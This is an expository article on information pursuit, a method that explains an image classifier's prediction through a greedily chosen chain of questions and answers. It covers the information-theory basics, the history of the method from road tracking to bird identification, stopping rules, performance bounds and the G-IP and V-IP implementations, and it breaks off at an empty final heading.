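# Information pursuit: explaining an image classifier's prediction by a chain of questions and answers

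## Background: image classifiers, explanations and the measurement of uncertainty

Information pursuit classifies an image by asking questions about it one at a time, such as whether the bird in it has a yellow belly. A program picks each new question for how much its answer should narrow down the possible classes. It stops once the answers point clearly enough to one class, and the questions and answers then serve as an explanation of the prediction. The idea comes from work on satellite photographs in the 1990s. From 2022 onwards, a group at Johns Hopkins University developed it into a way of building interpretable classifiers.

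### What a classifier outputs and why anyone wants reasons

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and outputs a probability for each class on a fixed list. For a photograph of a bird, the output might be 0.90 for one species, 0.06 for a close relative and the rest spread over the other species. The prediction is the class with the highest probability. Most current classifiers are deep neural networks, which compute these probabilities with millions of multiplications by learned weights. The intermediate values need not correspond to anything a person could describe. Researchers call such a classifier a black-box model.

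A probability alone is enough for some uses, but often not in medicine. Chattopadhyay, Slocum and colleagues (2022) note in *Interpretable by Design* that medical regulators have stressed the need for diagnostic algorithms to explain their decisions. A poster by Chattopadhyay and colleagues for the same work gives the example of a brain scan for which a black-box model outputs Alzheimer's disease at 98.6%. A doctor would want a reason, such as "since this region is abnormally dilated", and could then look at the region and disagree. Reasons can also expose a model that reaches correct answers from irrelevant evidence, such as a hospital's mark in the corner of the scan.

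What counts as a good reason depends on the task and on the person who needs it. Wheels, a windshield and doors are good reasons to say that a picture shows a car. A doctor deciding whether chest pain comes from a clot in the lungs needs a reason closer to a mechanism, such as a low level of D-dimer. D-dimer is a marker of clotting in the blood, so a low level makes a clot unlikely.

A saliency map scores each pixel or region by how much it mattered to the prediction, and is usually drawn as a heat map over the image. A concept-based explanation explains the prediction using named properties, such as a striped wing or a hooked bill. A query-answer chain lists the questions, or queries, that information pursuit selected for one picture, and their answers. The poster shows a chain of seven entries for a photograph of a Green Jay: perching shape, yes; all-purpose bill, yes; yellow belly, yes;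 yellow upperparts, no; yellow throat, no; black breast, yes; olive belly, yes.

### Post hoc explanation and interpretability by design

A post hoc explanation is produced after a classifier has been trained with no regard to explanation. A second procedure probes the finished model, for instance by changing parts of the picture and recording how the output changes. This is convenient because the classifier doesn't need retraining and so keeps its accuracy. But the second procedure only describes the model from outside, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues object that there is little guarantee such descriptions match how the model works.

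In a model that is interpretable by design, the explanation is part of the calculation that produces the prediction. Small decision trees are the classic example, since the path of yes/no splits that leads to a prediction is also the reason for it. Information pursuit is also interpretable by design, because the part of the system that predicts the class receives only the answers, so no unlisted feature of the picture can influence that last step. However, a neural network may well have supplied the answers, and the guarantee doesn't cover how it got them. Saliency maps are mostly post hoc, while concept-based explanations can be either post hoc or part of the model's design.

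Building the explanation into a model constrains the model. Many researchers believe that interpretability and accuracy trade off, and this belief largely explains why post hoc methods became more popular.

### Measuring uncertainty with twenty questions

In the game of twenty questions, one player thinks of something and the other tries to identify it with as few yes/no questions as possible. "Is it alive?" is a better opening question than "Is it my neighbour's cat?" because either answer to it rules out many possibilities. How much a question is expected to narrow the possibilities can be measured using information theory.

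Take a bird that belongs to one of four species, all equally likely. The uncertainty about its species is the *entropy*:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Here Y is the unknown class, p(y) is the probability of class y, and the sum runs over all classes. Entropy is measured in bits. Two equally likely classes have an entropy of 1 bit, four have 2 bits, and a class that is already certain has 0. Unequal probabilities lower the entropy, so two classes with probabilities 3/4 and 1/4 have an entropy of 0.811 bits. Any strategy that identifies the class through yes/no questions needs at least H(Y) questions on average.

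*Conditional entropy* is the uncertainty that remains, on average, after an answer A:

H(Y | A) = Σ p(a) H(Y | A = a)

A question that splits the four species into two pairs always leaves two candidates, so 1 bit of uncertainty remains. A question that singles out one species does worse, leaving 1.189 bits on average. One time in four the answer is yes and no uncertainty remains, but three times in four it is no, which leaves three candidates and log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits.

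*Mutual information* is the expected fall in entropy, and in this setting it usually goes by the name of information gain:

I(Y; A) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

The even split gains 2 − 1 = 1 bit and the 3-to-1 split gains 2 − 1.189 = 0.811 bits. Mutual information is symmetric, so the gain also equals H(A) − H(A | Y), the uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty about it that remains once the class is known. If the class determines the answer, the second term is zero and the gain is the entropy of the answer, which is why 0.811 appears again here. Careless answers make the second term positive and reduce the gain. An even split whose answer is wrong one time in ten gains 0.531 bits instead of 1.

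The gain of a question also depends on what has come before it. Suppose the four species, A to D, have these (invented) attributes:

| Question | A | B | C | D | Gain at the start | Gain after "yellow belly: yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow belly? | yes | yes | no | no | 1 bit | 0 |
| White throat? | yes | yes | no | no | 1 bit | 0 |
| Black crown? | yes | no | no | no | 0.811 bits | 1 bit |

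The throat question is initially one of the two best on the list, but it is useless after a yes about the belly, because the two remaining species, A and B, both have white throats. The crown question is weaker at first, but now it distinguishes species A from species B. A question's gain must therefore be computed given the history h, which is the questions asked so far about this picture and their answers. This gain is the *conditional* mutual information between the class Y and the answer A, I(Y; A | h) = H(Y | h) − H(Y | A, h). The probabilities of the classes given the history are the posterior. Information pursuit always selects the question for which this gain is largest.

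One more quantity compares two sets of probabilities over the same classes. The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* (KL divergence) of p from q is

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log₂ [p(y) / q(y)]

With p at 3/4 and 1/4 and q at 1/2 and 1/2, the Kullback-Leibler divergence of p from q is 0.189 bits. Swapping p and q gives 0.208 bits. The divergence is zero only when p and q agree, but because it can change when they are swapped, people call it distance-like rather than a distance. Chattopadhyay and colleagues list it among the measures one can use to see how much a chain leaves out, by comparing the class probabilities given the whole picture with those given only the chain. Information gain equals the average divergence of the probabilities after an answer from those before it. In the example, a yes about the belly changes four probabilities of 1/4 to 1/2, 1/2, 0 and 0, a divergence of 1 bit.

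### From roads to birds

Researchers applied this arithmetic to images before deep learning. An early example is Jedynak and Rozé (1995), *Tracking Roads in Satellite Images by Playing Twenty Questions*, but the standard reference is Geman and Jedynak (1996), *An Active Testing Model for Tracking Roads in Satellite Images*. The unknown was the position of a road, and the questions were matched filters, small pattern detectors that respond when a patch of the image resembles a short stretch of road. Given a starting point and a direction, the program worked out which test would remove the most uncertainty about the road's position, ran it, updated the probabilities and repeated the process. In images with ten-metre resolution, it followed highways in southern France for around a hundred kilometres without manual help.

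Geman and Jedynak called the strategy active testing. It resembles a decision tree, but a decision tree fixes every question in advance for every possible sequence of answers, so it becomes too large to build when there are many questions. Active testing computes only the branch needed for the current image.

This early work aimed to save computation rather than to explain predictions, and a filter response is not a reason that a layperson could assess. The same is true of the face finder that Sznitman and Jedynak (2010) built on the method in *Active Testing for Face Detection and Localization*. It asked questions that took little computation to answer, such as what share of the pixels in a window were edge pixels, and used the answers to decide where to run a more computationally demanding face detector. They reported accuracy similar to that of an exhaustive search, with far fewer runs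 of the detector.

In *Visual Recognition with Humans in the Loop* (2010), Steve Branson and colleagues introduced questions with a plain meaning by having people answer them. Their system helps users identify a bird they can see but can't name. It selects questions such as "Is the belly spotted?" and "Is the wing white?", then combines the user's answers with its own analysis of the photograph to rank 200 species. In a follow-up, *Multiclass Recognition and Part Localization with Humans in the Loop* (2011), Wah, Branson and colleagues also let users click on body parts and chose questions according to how long they take to answer.

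Branson, Van Horn and colleagues (2014) brought this work together in *The Ignorant Led by the Blind*, using 312 yes/no attributes from a birding website and answers from paid online workers. One of their experiments used only the answers, without computer vision. When the simulated user's answers matched the recorded attributes of each species exactly, accuracy reached 100% within eight questions, close to the minimum for 200 classes (log₂ 200 is 7.6). With the workers' real answers, accuracy levelled off at around 20%. People disagree about whether a wing is brown or buff, and if a system treats every answer as certain, a single mismatch permanently reduces the probability of the right species to zero.

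They addressed this by estimating, for each species, how often people say yes to each question. Accuracy then kept rising with more answers, though the chains had to be longer. As the 0.531-bit example would suggest, the program also came to favour questions that divide the species roughly in half and that people answer reliably. In a live trial, 20 newcomers to birding, helped by a vision system that was then only about 30% accurate by itself, identified 54% of the birds correctly and took 74 seconds on average.

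### The independence assumption

To compute an information gain, a program needs the probability of every possible answer given every possible history. No dataset is large enough to estimate all these probabilities by counting. The bird dataset in the 2014 paper has 11,788 photographs, or about 59 per species, while six yes/no questions have 64 possible patterns of answers, which is more than the number of photographs of a typical species.

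The road tracker and the bird identifier got around this in the same way. Both assumed that answers are independent once the class is known:

p(a₁, …, aₙ | y) = p(a₁ | y) × … × p(aₙ | y)

For the road tracker, "class" means the position of the road. Under this assumption, the bird program needs only one number per species and attribute, 62,400 in all, and it can update its posterior after each answer with one multiplication per species. Branson and colleagues defended the assumption by arguing that a species largely determines its attributes, and that human observers can allow for pose and lighting when they judge those attributes.

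Real attributes aren't independent within a class. In many bird species the male is brightly coloured and the female is drab, so a red back and a red belly tend to appear together or not at all. A photograph taken from behind hides both the belly and the breast, and poor light shifts several colour answers in the same direction. Sznitman and Jedynak acknowledged the equivalent problem with faces, calling the assumption "clearly a simplification" because many of their questions use the same pixels.

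Treating redundant answers as independent makes a classifier overconfident. Suppose two species are equally likely at the start, red plumage appears in half the photographs of the first and a tenth of those of the second, and the back and belly always match. A red belly makes the odds 5 to 1 for the first species, a probability of 83%. A red back then adds no information, but a program that assumes independence multiplies the odds by five again, giving 25 to 1, or 96%. If the throat always matches too, counting it as a third independent answer raises the probability above 99%.

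So the program counts the same evidence several times. It also computes a positive gain for questions whose true gain is zero, and may ask one of them next. This can be tolerable in a system that only has to rank the right class first, and the face finder performed well despite it. I think the sources imply that an explanation is more vulnerable, because the inflated probability can end the chain before its answers justify the prediction.

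Chattopadhyay and colleagues, including Geman himself, judged the assumption largely inadequate for most prediction tasks they met in practice. They replaced it with the weaker assumption that answers are independent given both the class and a set of hidden variables representing influences such as pose and lighting.

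## The case for question chains and the rule that selects each question

### Four properties of a good explanation

Researchers have no agreed definition of interpretability. The Johns Hopkins group's project page, *Information Pursuit*, contrasts this with privacy research, where the formal notion of differential privacy has become central. Chattopadhyay and colleagues start from what people seem to want from an explanation and propose that it should be task-dependent, compositional, concise and sufficient.

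*Task-dependent* means the explanation uses terms that suit the problem and the reader. In information pursuit, the user supplies these terms in advance as a fixed list of questions, called the query set. For bird photographs, the list might cover plumage colours and bill shapes. For handwritten digits, each query might be a small patch of the picture, with the pixels in that patch as its answer. *Compositional* means the explanation combines basic units that each have a meaning, as a sentence combines words. *Concise* means it uses as few units as possible, and *sufficient* means nothing outside the explanation affected the prediction.

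The argument for query-answer chains is that they have these properties by construction if the query set is good. Chattopadhyay and colleagues contrast them with a neural decision tree, in which a network learns from data how to split the images at each step. Such a tree also yields a path from the root to a prediction, but the path is compositional only in form if it is unclear what the splits mean. When they compared the bird photographs that went left at the root with those that went right, it was unclear what distinguished the two groups.

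The properties can also conflict. On handwritten digits, the program needed an average of 21.1 queries to reach 99% confidence when each query revealed a single pixel, and 4.6 when each revealed a patch of 4 × 4 pixels. But the shorter chains used more pixels, 54.7 on average instead of 21.1, and each patch was harder to describe. Chattopadhyay and colleagues settled on 3 × 3 patches. A query that revealed the whole picture would end every chain after one step and explain nothing, so chain length is a useful measure only when the queries are a sensible size.

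### The shortest sufficient chain as an optimisation problem

A *strategy* is a rule that takes the history and returns either the next question or a signal to stop. Chattopadhyay and colleagues look for the strategy π that solves this problem:

minimise E[number of questions π asks about X]

subject to E[d(p(Y | X), p(Y | chain for X))] ≤ ε

X is the image, Y is its class and E is an average over images. The function d, usually the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of class probabilities are. The first line expresses conciseness. The second expresses approximate sufficiency, meaning that someone who has only the chain should assign nearly the same class probabilities as someone who has the whole image. The tolerance ε sets how far apart the two sets of probabilities may be. The other two properties don't appear in the formula because they are already built into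 the query set.

The picture carries I(X; Y) bits of information about the class. With the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the constraint simplifies to requiring that the questions' information gains add up, on average, to at least I(X; Y) − ε bits. The task is therefore to collect at least that many bits in as few questions as possible.

In an invented example, the program has three questions for telling apart four equally likely animals. Hooves are visible in only 80% of the zebra and bison pictures because grass hides them in the rest.

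| Question | Zebra | Bison | Tiger | Dolphin | Gain at the start | Gain after "stripes: yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes? | yes | no | yes | no | 1 bit | already asked |
| Four legs? | yes | yes | yes | no | 0.811 bits | 0 |
| Hooves? | yes in 80% | yes in 80% | no | no | 0.610 bits | 0.610 bits |

With three questions, one could write down every strategy and compare them. The bird dataset has 312 questions, which allow far too many strategies for this. The first question can be any of the 312, each of its two answers can lead to any of the remaining 311, and each of the four resulting histories can lead to any of the remaining 310. The first three steps alone can therefore be arranged in about 2.8 × 10¹⁷ ways. Hyafil and Rivest proved in 1976 that the general problem of finding the best strategy is NP-complete, so nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case in a reasonable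 time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

### The greedy rule

Information pursuit replaces this search with a rule that looks one step ahead. At each step it selects the question whose answer A has the largest gain given the history h, which is empty at the start:

next question = the one that maximises I(Y; A | h)

Geman and Jedynak used this rule to track roads. *Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models* (2025) gives the equivalent rule of picking the question that will leave the least uncertainty about the class on average. For the birds, the program compares at most 312 gains at each step, though estimating them from data is a separate difficulty.

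In the example, the program asks "stripes?" first. If the answer is no, the bison and the dolphin remain, and "four legs?" separates them. If the answer is yes, the zebra and the tiger remain. Both have four legs, so asking "four legs?" would gain no information, while "hooves?" still gains 0.610 bits and comes next. If the answer to "hooves?" is yes, the animal is the zebra. If it is no, the probability is 5/6 for the tiger and 1/6 for the zebra, because the answer is always no for a tiger and is no one time in five for a zebra.

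The greedy strategy asks two questions about each picture. Three pictures in ten end with a 5/6 probability of tiger, which leaves 0.650 bits of uncertainty, and the rest end with none, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.195 bits. This meets a tolerance of 0.2 bits, and no strategy built from these three questions can meet it with fewer questions. Even all three answers don't distinguish a tiger from a zebra in long grass, so no strategy can meet a tolerance of 0.1 bits, however it selects questions. In the terms of Chattopadhyay and colleagues, this query set isn't sufficient for that tolerance.

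### When to stop asking

The tolerance ε applies to an average over all images, which a program can't observe when classifying a single image. The program needs a test for a single history, and the group has used three such tests.

The *gain rule* ends the chain when no remaining question has an information gain above a small threshold. The *threshold rule* ends it when the posterior of the leading class reaches a set level, such as 0.99. Chattopadhyay, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Variational Information Pursuit for Interpretable Predictions*, added a *stability rule*, which ends the chain when the entropy of the posterior has stopped falling for a set number of steps. Some experiments use none of these rules and fix the same number of questions for every picture.

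For the striped animal with no visible hooves, the probability of a tiger is 5/6, or 83%. With a threshold of 0.8, the program stops there and predicts a tiger. With a threshold of 0.99, it asks the only remaining question, "four legs?", but the answer is certain to be yes, so the program runs out of questions with the probability still at 83%. The gain rule would stop before that question because its gain is zero. The stability rule requires at least one answer that changes nothing, so the program would ask about the legs and then stop.

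Which rule suits a task depends on how fully the image determines the class. Chattopadhyay and colleagues recommend the threshold rule where the image practically determines the class, as with digits. Where the class stays ambiguous even with all the evidence, the posterior may never reach 0.99, and a threshold would keep the program asking useless questions. The gain rule and the stability rule handle such cases. They are closely related because information gain is the expected fall in entropy, and the stability rule uses the fall produced by the answer actually received. The stability rule therefore doesn't require the program to calculate the gain.

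A single answer is an unreliable basis for stopping, however. Suppose the probability of tiger is 5/6 and that of zebra is 1/6, and the next answer favours zebra by five to one. The two are now equally likely, and the entropy has risen from 0.650 bits to 1. The rule counts this large shift as stability because it only checks whether the entropy fell by more than ε. Requiring several steps in a row without such a fall makes the program less likely to stop at a point like this.

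The gain rule also has a logical gap. Chattopadhyay and colleagues prove that once a chain is sufficient, every further question has a gain of zero. Their rule assumes the converse, that a chain is sufficient once the gain is near zero, and they call it "optimistic". In the example, the gain rule stops at 83%, although looking at the whole picture would show whether the animal is a tiger or a zebra. One in six of the pictures that reach this point shows a zebra, and for those pictures "stripes: yes; hooves: no" looks like an equally good reason to predict a tiger.

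### The chain for a Great Crested Flycatcher

The 2022 bird experiment used the same species and attributes as Branson and colleagues, but a neural network answered the questions from the photograph. For a picture of a Great Crested Flycatcher, the first five answers established that the bird has a perching shape, an all-purpose bill and a yellow belly, and that neither its throat nor its upperparts are yellow. The posterior was then concentrated on the Great Crested Flycatcher, the Green Jay, Scott's Oriole and the Tropical Kingbird.

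The sixth question was whether the bird had a black breast. The Green Jay and Scott's Oriole have one and the other two candidates don't, so the question split the four evenly, and the answer, no, counted against the jay and the oriole. The seventh was whether the bird had a buff-coloured back, which the flycatcher has and the greyish-backed kingbird lacks. If every answer were certain, the chain could have ended there. It took nine questions to reach 99% confidence, presumably because the program's probability model allows for mistakes by the network that supplies the answers.

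The chain for the Green Jay from the group's poster begins with the same five questions and answers. The sixth question is also the same, but this time the answer is yes, and the next question is about an olive belly. As in a decision tree, the two pictures follow the same path until an answer differs.

The first question is the same for every picture, because the program has no answers yet and can only pick the question that is best on average over all pictures. Another program may estimate the gains differently and start with a different question. On the same bird dataset, the system that Chattopadhyay and colleagues published in 2023 starts with a question about the shape of the bill. In their illustration, it reaches 99% confidence that the bird is a Laysan Albatross after 14 questions.

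Since the same history always leads to the same next step, one complete chain can never be the beginning of another. Chattopadhyay and colleagues call this property *prefix-free*, a term from coding theory. Without it, the same list of answers could justify a prediction for one picture and be only the first part of a chain that leads to a different prediction for another.

Like the road tracker, the program computes only the branch that the current picture follows. An ordinary decision tree divides the training pictures among its branches as it grows, so after a few splits each branch has too few pictures to determine the next question. Information pursuit can follow very deep branches because it takes its probabilities from a model fitted to all the training pictures. When it sorted news headlines by topic, using questions about whether single words were present, it asked about 199 questions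 on average. A full tree of that depth would have 2¹⁹⁹ endpoints. In the 2022 experiments, information pursuit was also more accurate on all five datasets than a conventional tree using the same questions.

Proponents also value the order of the questions, because a reader can follow how the posterior changes with each answer. In one run on a handwritten 6, the first patch, near the centre of the picture, contained part of a vertical stroke, and the program put most of its probability on the digit 1. The next patch, about three pixels lower, contained a horizontal stroke, and the probability moved to 2, 3, 6 and 8. After four patches, the program was more than 90% confident of a 6. The reader can see the early wrong guess and the answer that corrected it, which a saliency map cannot show because it describes only the final prediction.

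### How close the greedy rule comes to the shortest chain

The greedy rule may produce longer chains than necessary, because a question with a large gain can leave the program with poor questions afterwards. The number of extra questions depends heavily on the query set.

In the most favourable case, the program may ask any yes/no question about the image whose answer the class determines, so it can ask whether the image belongs to any group of classes. The gain of such a question is the entropy of its answer, so the program chooses the question that divides the probability most nearly in half. Chattopadhyay and colleagues show that the average length of a greedy chain then lies between H(Y) and H(Y) + 1, or between 7.64 and 8.64 questions for 200 equally likely species. Since no strategy can average fewer than H(Y) questions, the greedy strategy needs at most one more question on average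 than the best possible strategy.

Real query sets are far more restricted. Few groups of bird species have a visible attribute that all their members share and all other birds lack. The 2022 paper left open what guarantees hold for such restricted query sets. Loveland had shown in 1985 that for some problems the greedy rule needs at least |Y|/16 times as many questions as the best strategy, where |Y| is the number of classes. With 200 classes, that is at least 12.5 times as many.

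Chattopadhyay, Haeffele and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Bounds for Active Binary Testing with Information Maximization*, closed much of this gap. They noticed that real query sets usually contain some broad questions and some narrow ones, so that a fairly even split is nearly always on offer. Suppose that at every step until the class is known, the selected question has a probability of yes within δ of one half. Then the average number of questions is at most

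H(Y) / H₂(½ + δ)

where H₂(p) is the entropy of a yes/no answer with probability p of yes. The proof follows the bits. Each question gains at least H₂(½ + δ) bits, and there are only H(Y) bits to gain. If δ is 0, every split is even, each question gains a full bit and the limit is H(Y). Even at δ = 0.4, which allows questions that nine pictures in ten answer the same way, the limit is only about twice H(Y).

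They tested the formula on the bird data and on a set of 50 animals with 85 yes/no attributes, using the recorded attributes of each class as the answers. The table also includes two earlier limits, one from Loveland that relies on the same assumption about even splits and one that Dasgupta derived in 2004 without any such assumption.

| | Birds | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| δ | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| H(Y) | 7.64 | 5.64 |
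| Questions the greedy rule needed, on average | 7.70 | 5.73 |
| Limit of 2024 | 8.93 | 6.17 |
| Loveland's limit | 17.44 | 12.69 |
| Dasgupta's limit | 161.86 | 88.31 |

The greedy rule needed an average of 5.73 questions to identify one of 50 equally likely animals, which is about as few as possible. Because each chain has a whole number of questions, even a perfect strategy needs 5.72 on average. The new limit can't be improved without further assumptions, because Chattopadhyay and colleagues constructed a case that reaches it exactly. In that case, the program can only ask about one class at a time, and each class takes the same share of the probability left by the classes before it.

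These results apply when the class determines every answer. To meet this condition for the birds, Chattopadhyay and colleagues gave every photograph of a species the majority answer for that species on each question, which removes the differences between males and females and between front and back views. So the experiment concerns descriptions of species more than pictures. The 2022 experiment used a neural network to answer from actual photographs, as well as a different stopping rule, and its average chain had 14.7 questions, almost twice as many.

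A second theorem allows for wrong answers. If each answer is flipped at random with probability α, independently of everything else, the limit becomes

H(Y) / (H₂(½ + δ) − H₂(α))

For the birds, with δ held at 0.22 and one answer in ten wrong, this gives about 20 questions instead of 8.93. Another of their results limits the confidence that the theorem can cover to about 97% at these values, so the theorem offers no guarantee for a program that has to reach 99%.

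Chattopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that δ is unknown in advance for a new query set; for the birds and animals, they found it by running the greedy rule on the data. They also acknowledge that real mistakes tend to depend on the class and to occur together, whereas the theorem assumes they are independent of the class and of each other.

A different kind of guarantee fixes the number of questions and compares how much information they collect. *BALAR*, a 2026 paper on choosing which questions to ask users, shows that if the answers are independent once the target is known, greedy selection collects at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the information in the best set of the same size chosen in advance. Chattopadhyay and colleagues dropped the earlier independence assumption in 2022 to get more realistic probabilities, and so gave up this guarantee.

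### Answers that are informative only together

Suppose the left and right halves of a card are each black or white, with all four combinations equally likely. The class is "same" if the halves match and "different" if they don't. The program can ask "is the left half black?" and "is the right half black?". Either answer to the first question leaves one matching and one non-matching combination, so the class is still at 50–50 and the gain is zero. The second question alone also has zero gain, but the two answers together determine the class.

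Logicians call this relation *exclusive or* because the class depends on whether exactly one of two statements is true. At the start no question has any gain, so a program that applied the gain rule without further checks would stop with an empty chain and a prediction no better than chance. Chattopadhyay and colleagues discuss such a case in their 2022 appendix to explain why their program looks further ahead before stopping. It stops only if the gain stays below the threshold at the current step and after each of the next T questions, with T tuned on data. For the cards, T = 1 is enough, because once the program picks one half arbitrarily, the gain of the other half jumps from 0 to 1 bit.

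This repair works only if the program asks one of the two relevant questions by chance. If two questions among 312 jointly determine the class and the rest are irrelevant, every gain is zero and the choice is arbitrary. With T = 5, the chance that five arbitrary questions include at least one of the pair is about 3%. If the class depended on three answers in this way, the program would have to ask two of the three questions by chance before the third showed any gain. The look-ahead also changes only when the program stops, and the program still ranks questions by their immediate gain.

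The ranking matters most when the number of questions is limited. If the cards also include two weak clues, each worth 0.01 bits, and only two questions are allowed, the greedy program asks for both clues and gains at most 0.02 bits, while the two halves would have given it a full bit. Weaker clues can make the greedy program's fraction of the available information arbitrarily small. Information gain therefore has no general guarantee for a fixed number of questions. *ReCAP* (Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues, 2026) raises this as an objection to information pursuit in medicine. Some rules for diagnosing skin lesions combine several criteria, and a finding that means little alone may matter a great deal in combination with another.

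The guarantees for the greedy rule don't conflict with this failure, because their assumptions exclude it. If the class fixes every answer, as in the 2024 experiment on birds and animals, a question has zero gain only when its answer is already known. On the cards, the class "same" doesn't fix the colour of the left half. The independence assumption in *BALAR* fails too, since among matching cards the colour of one half reveals the colour of the other. Exclusive-or effects therefore need answers that vary within a class and depend on one another, as they do in photographs of real birds. The theorems don't establish how often such effects are strong enough to mislead the greedy rule on real images, which has to be tested empirically.

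Nahiduzzaman and colleagues instead have the program choose the question expected to eliminate the most pairs of possible cases with different diagnoses, weighted by probability. The cards form four such pairs at the start. If the left half is black, only the black-black and black-white cards remain, and they form one pair. The question therefore scores immediately, because it has eliminated three of the four pairs. They prove that, under this measure, greedy selection achieves at least 63% of the best possible score for a given number of questions, even compared with strategies that adapt to the answers.

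A drawback of the measure is that a question can score well without revealing anything about the class. Suppose half the cards of each kind have a creased corner. The answer to "Is the corner creased?" gives the program no information about the class, yet either answer eliminates half the possible cards and therefore three-quarters of the pairs, the same proportion as the question about the left half. Nahiduzzaman and colleagues handle such questions by deleting from the finished chain any answer whose removal leaves the diagnosis unchanged. On five medical datasets, they report higher accuracy than the strongest competing method with fewer than half as many questions in the explanation. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new measure, because their system also deletes questions in this way and excludes answers that are too uncertain.

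## How the most informative question is computed

### Why counting training images fails

The simplest way to estimate an information gain is to count training images, but this works only for the first question or two. The program would collect the images whose answers match the history, tabulate their classes by the answer to each remaining question, and calculate the gain from the table. If every answer in the bird dataset halved the number of matching photographs, about 12 of the 11,788 would remain after ten questions and fewer than one after 14, about the length of an average chain in the 2022 experiment. Image patches use up the data faster. A patch of 3 × 3 black or white pixels has 512 possible answers, so two separate patches have 262,144 possible pairs of answers, but MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has only 60,000 training images.

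Estimates based on few photographs can also overstate how informative a question is. Suppose only two photographs match the history, and they show different species. Every question whose answer differs between them seems to gain a full bit, even if the difference comes from a shadow. The program may have dozens of such questions and no way to tell which are useful and which differ by accident. A workable estimator therefore also has to learn from images that don't match the history.

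### A probability model of all the answers

In 2022 Chattopadhyay and colleagues did this by fitting one probability model to the class and all the answers together. Their approach now goes by the name of generative information pursuit, or G-IP. The model represents hidden influences on the answers, such as pose, by a list of numbers z, called the hidden vector. It factorises as

p(answers, z, y) = p(y) p(z) ∏ p(a_q | z, y)

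where a_q is the answer to question q and the product runs over the whole query set.

Including z removes the double counting that the older independence assumption caused. In the earlier example of two species whose back and belly always match in colour, let z be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let the plumage be red when z is below 0.5 for the first species and below 0.1 for the second. This reproduces the earlier proportions. If the belly is red, z must be below the threshold for that species, so the back must be red too. The question about the back therefore has a gain of zero, and the posterior stays at 83% instead of rising to 96%.

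A variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks, learns what z represents from data. The encoder takes an image's answers and class and produces hidden vectors that could account for those answers. The decoder takes a hidden vector and a class and outputs a probability for each possible answer to each question. Training rewards the pair for assigning a high probability to the actual answers and penalises the encoder for vectors that stray far from a standard Gaussian distribution, which serves as p(z). For the birds, Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained the autoencoder on the answering model's answers rather than the human labels, so the probabilities reflect that model's mistakes.

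Once the decoder is ready, the program repeats four steps, with h standing for the history:

1. For each class y, it draws N hidden vectors z₁, …, z_N that are consistent with the history.
2. It averages the decoder's outputs over these vectors to get the probability of each answer: p(a | y, h) ≈ (1/N) Σ p(a | zᵢ, y).
3. It multiplies by the current posterior to get p(a, y | h), and from this computes the gain of every question, Σ p(a, y | h) log₂ [p(a, y | h) / (p(a | h) p(y | h))], where the sum runs over all answers and classes.
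4. It asks the question with the largest gain and updates the posterior by Bayes' rule: p(y | h, a) ∝ p(a | y, h) p(y | h).

Before the first question there is no history, and the program draws the hidden vectors straight from p(z). Later this would be wasteful, because most vectors drawn that way would contradict the answers already received. The program instead uses the *unadjusted Langevin algorithm*, which moves a hidden vector around in small steps:

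z_new = z + η ∇U(z) + √(2η) ζ, with U(z) = log p(h | z, y) + log p(z)

Here η is the step size and ζ is fresh Gaussian noise. The gradient ∇U points towards hidden vectors that make the observed answers more probable, and the noise keeps the search from settling on the single best one. After many steps, the algorithm has visited vectors roughly in proportion to their probability given the class and the history. It omits a correction that would make the proportions exact. The program saves some time by starting each search where the previous one ended.

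One step takes on the order of N + |Q|m operations, where N is the number of Langevin steps, |Q| is the number of questions and m is the number of combinations of an answer and a class. This counts everything a graphics processor can do in one batch as a single operation. For the birds, m is 2 × 200 = 400, and the program needs 124,800 probabilities per step. For 3 × 3 patches of handwritten digits, m is 512 × 10 = 5,120, and with 676 patch positions the program needs about 3.5 million probabilities per step. Chattopadhyay and colleagues drew 12,000 samples per step for both tasks.

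Overlapping patches also break the factorisation. Two patches that share pixels can't be independent given z and y, because the shared pixels must agree. For pictures of this kind, the researchers modelled individual pixels instead. They calculated a patch's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its pixels, leaving out any pixels that earlier patches had revealed.

### Learning to pick the question directly

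G-IP estimates the probability of every answer under every class, but uses these millions of numbers only to pick the top-ranked question. Chattopadhyay and colleagues questioned whether these estimates were necessary. Their variational information pursuit (V-IP), presented at the ICLR conference in 2023, replaces the probability model with two networks. The querier g maps a history to the next question, and the predictor f maps a history to a posterior.

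Training draws an image X and a partial history S for that image. The querier picks a question q = g(S), the program adds its answer to the history, and the predictor outputs class probabilities. The two networks together minimise

E[ D( P(Y | X) ‖ f(Y | q(X), S) ) ]

The training objective is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence of P(Y | X), the class probabilities given the whole picture, from the probabilities that the predictor assigns after one more answer. Labelled images are enough for training, even though P(Y | X) is unknown, because the divergence differs from the cross-entropy loss, −log f(correct class), only by an amount that neither network can influence.

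Nothing in this objective mentions information gain, yet minimising it recovers the greedy rule. To see why, fix one history s and write P for the true probabilities. The loss for this history is the average of log P(Y | X) − log f(Y | q(X), s). Adding and subtracting the log of the true posterior after the answer, P(Y | q(X), s), splits it in two:

E[ log P(Y | X) / P(Y | q(X), s) ] + E[ log P(Y | q(X), s) / f(Y | q(X), s) ]

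The first part is I(X; Y | q(X), s), the information about the class that the picture still holds once the answer is known. The second part is the predictor's own error, the average divergence of the true posterior from the predictor's. The picture determines the answer, so the information in the picture is the information in the answer plus whatever the picture holds beyond it:

I(X; Y | s) = I(q(X); Y | s) + I(X; Y | q(X), s)

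Substituting this into the first part gives

loss = I(X; Y | s) − I(q(X); Y | s) + predictor's error

The first term doesn't depend on the question, and a perfect predictor brings the last term to zero for any question. The querier can then lower the loss only by raising the middle term, the information gain, so the best querier picks the question with the largest gain.

The animals from the previous section give a numerical check. After "stripes: yes", the zebra and the tiger are equally likely, and the whole picture would show which one it is, so the first term is 1 bit. Asking "Four legs?" gains no information and leaves a loss of 1 bit. Asking "Hooves?" gains 0.610 bits and leaves a loss of 0.390 bits.

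### Training the querier and the predictor

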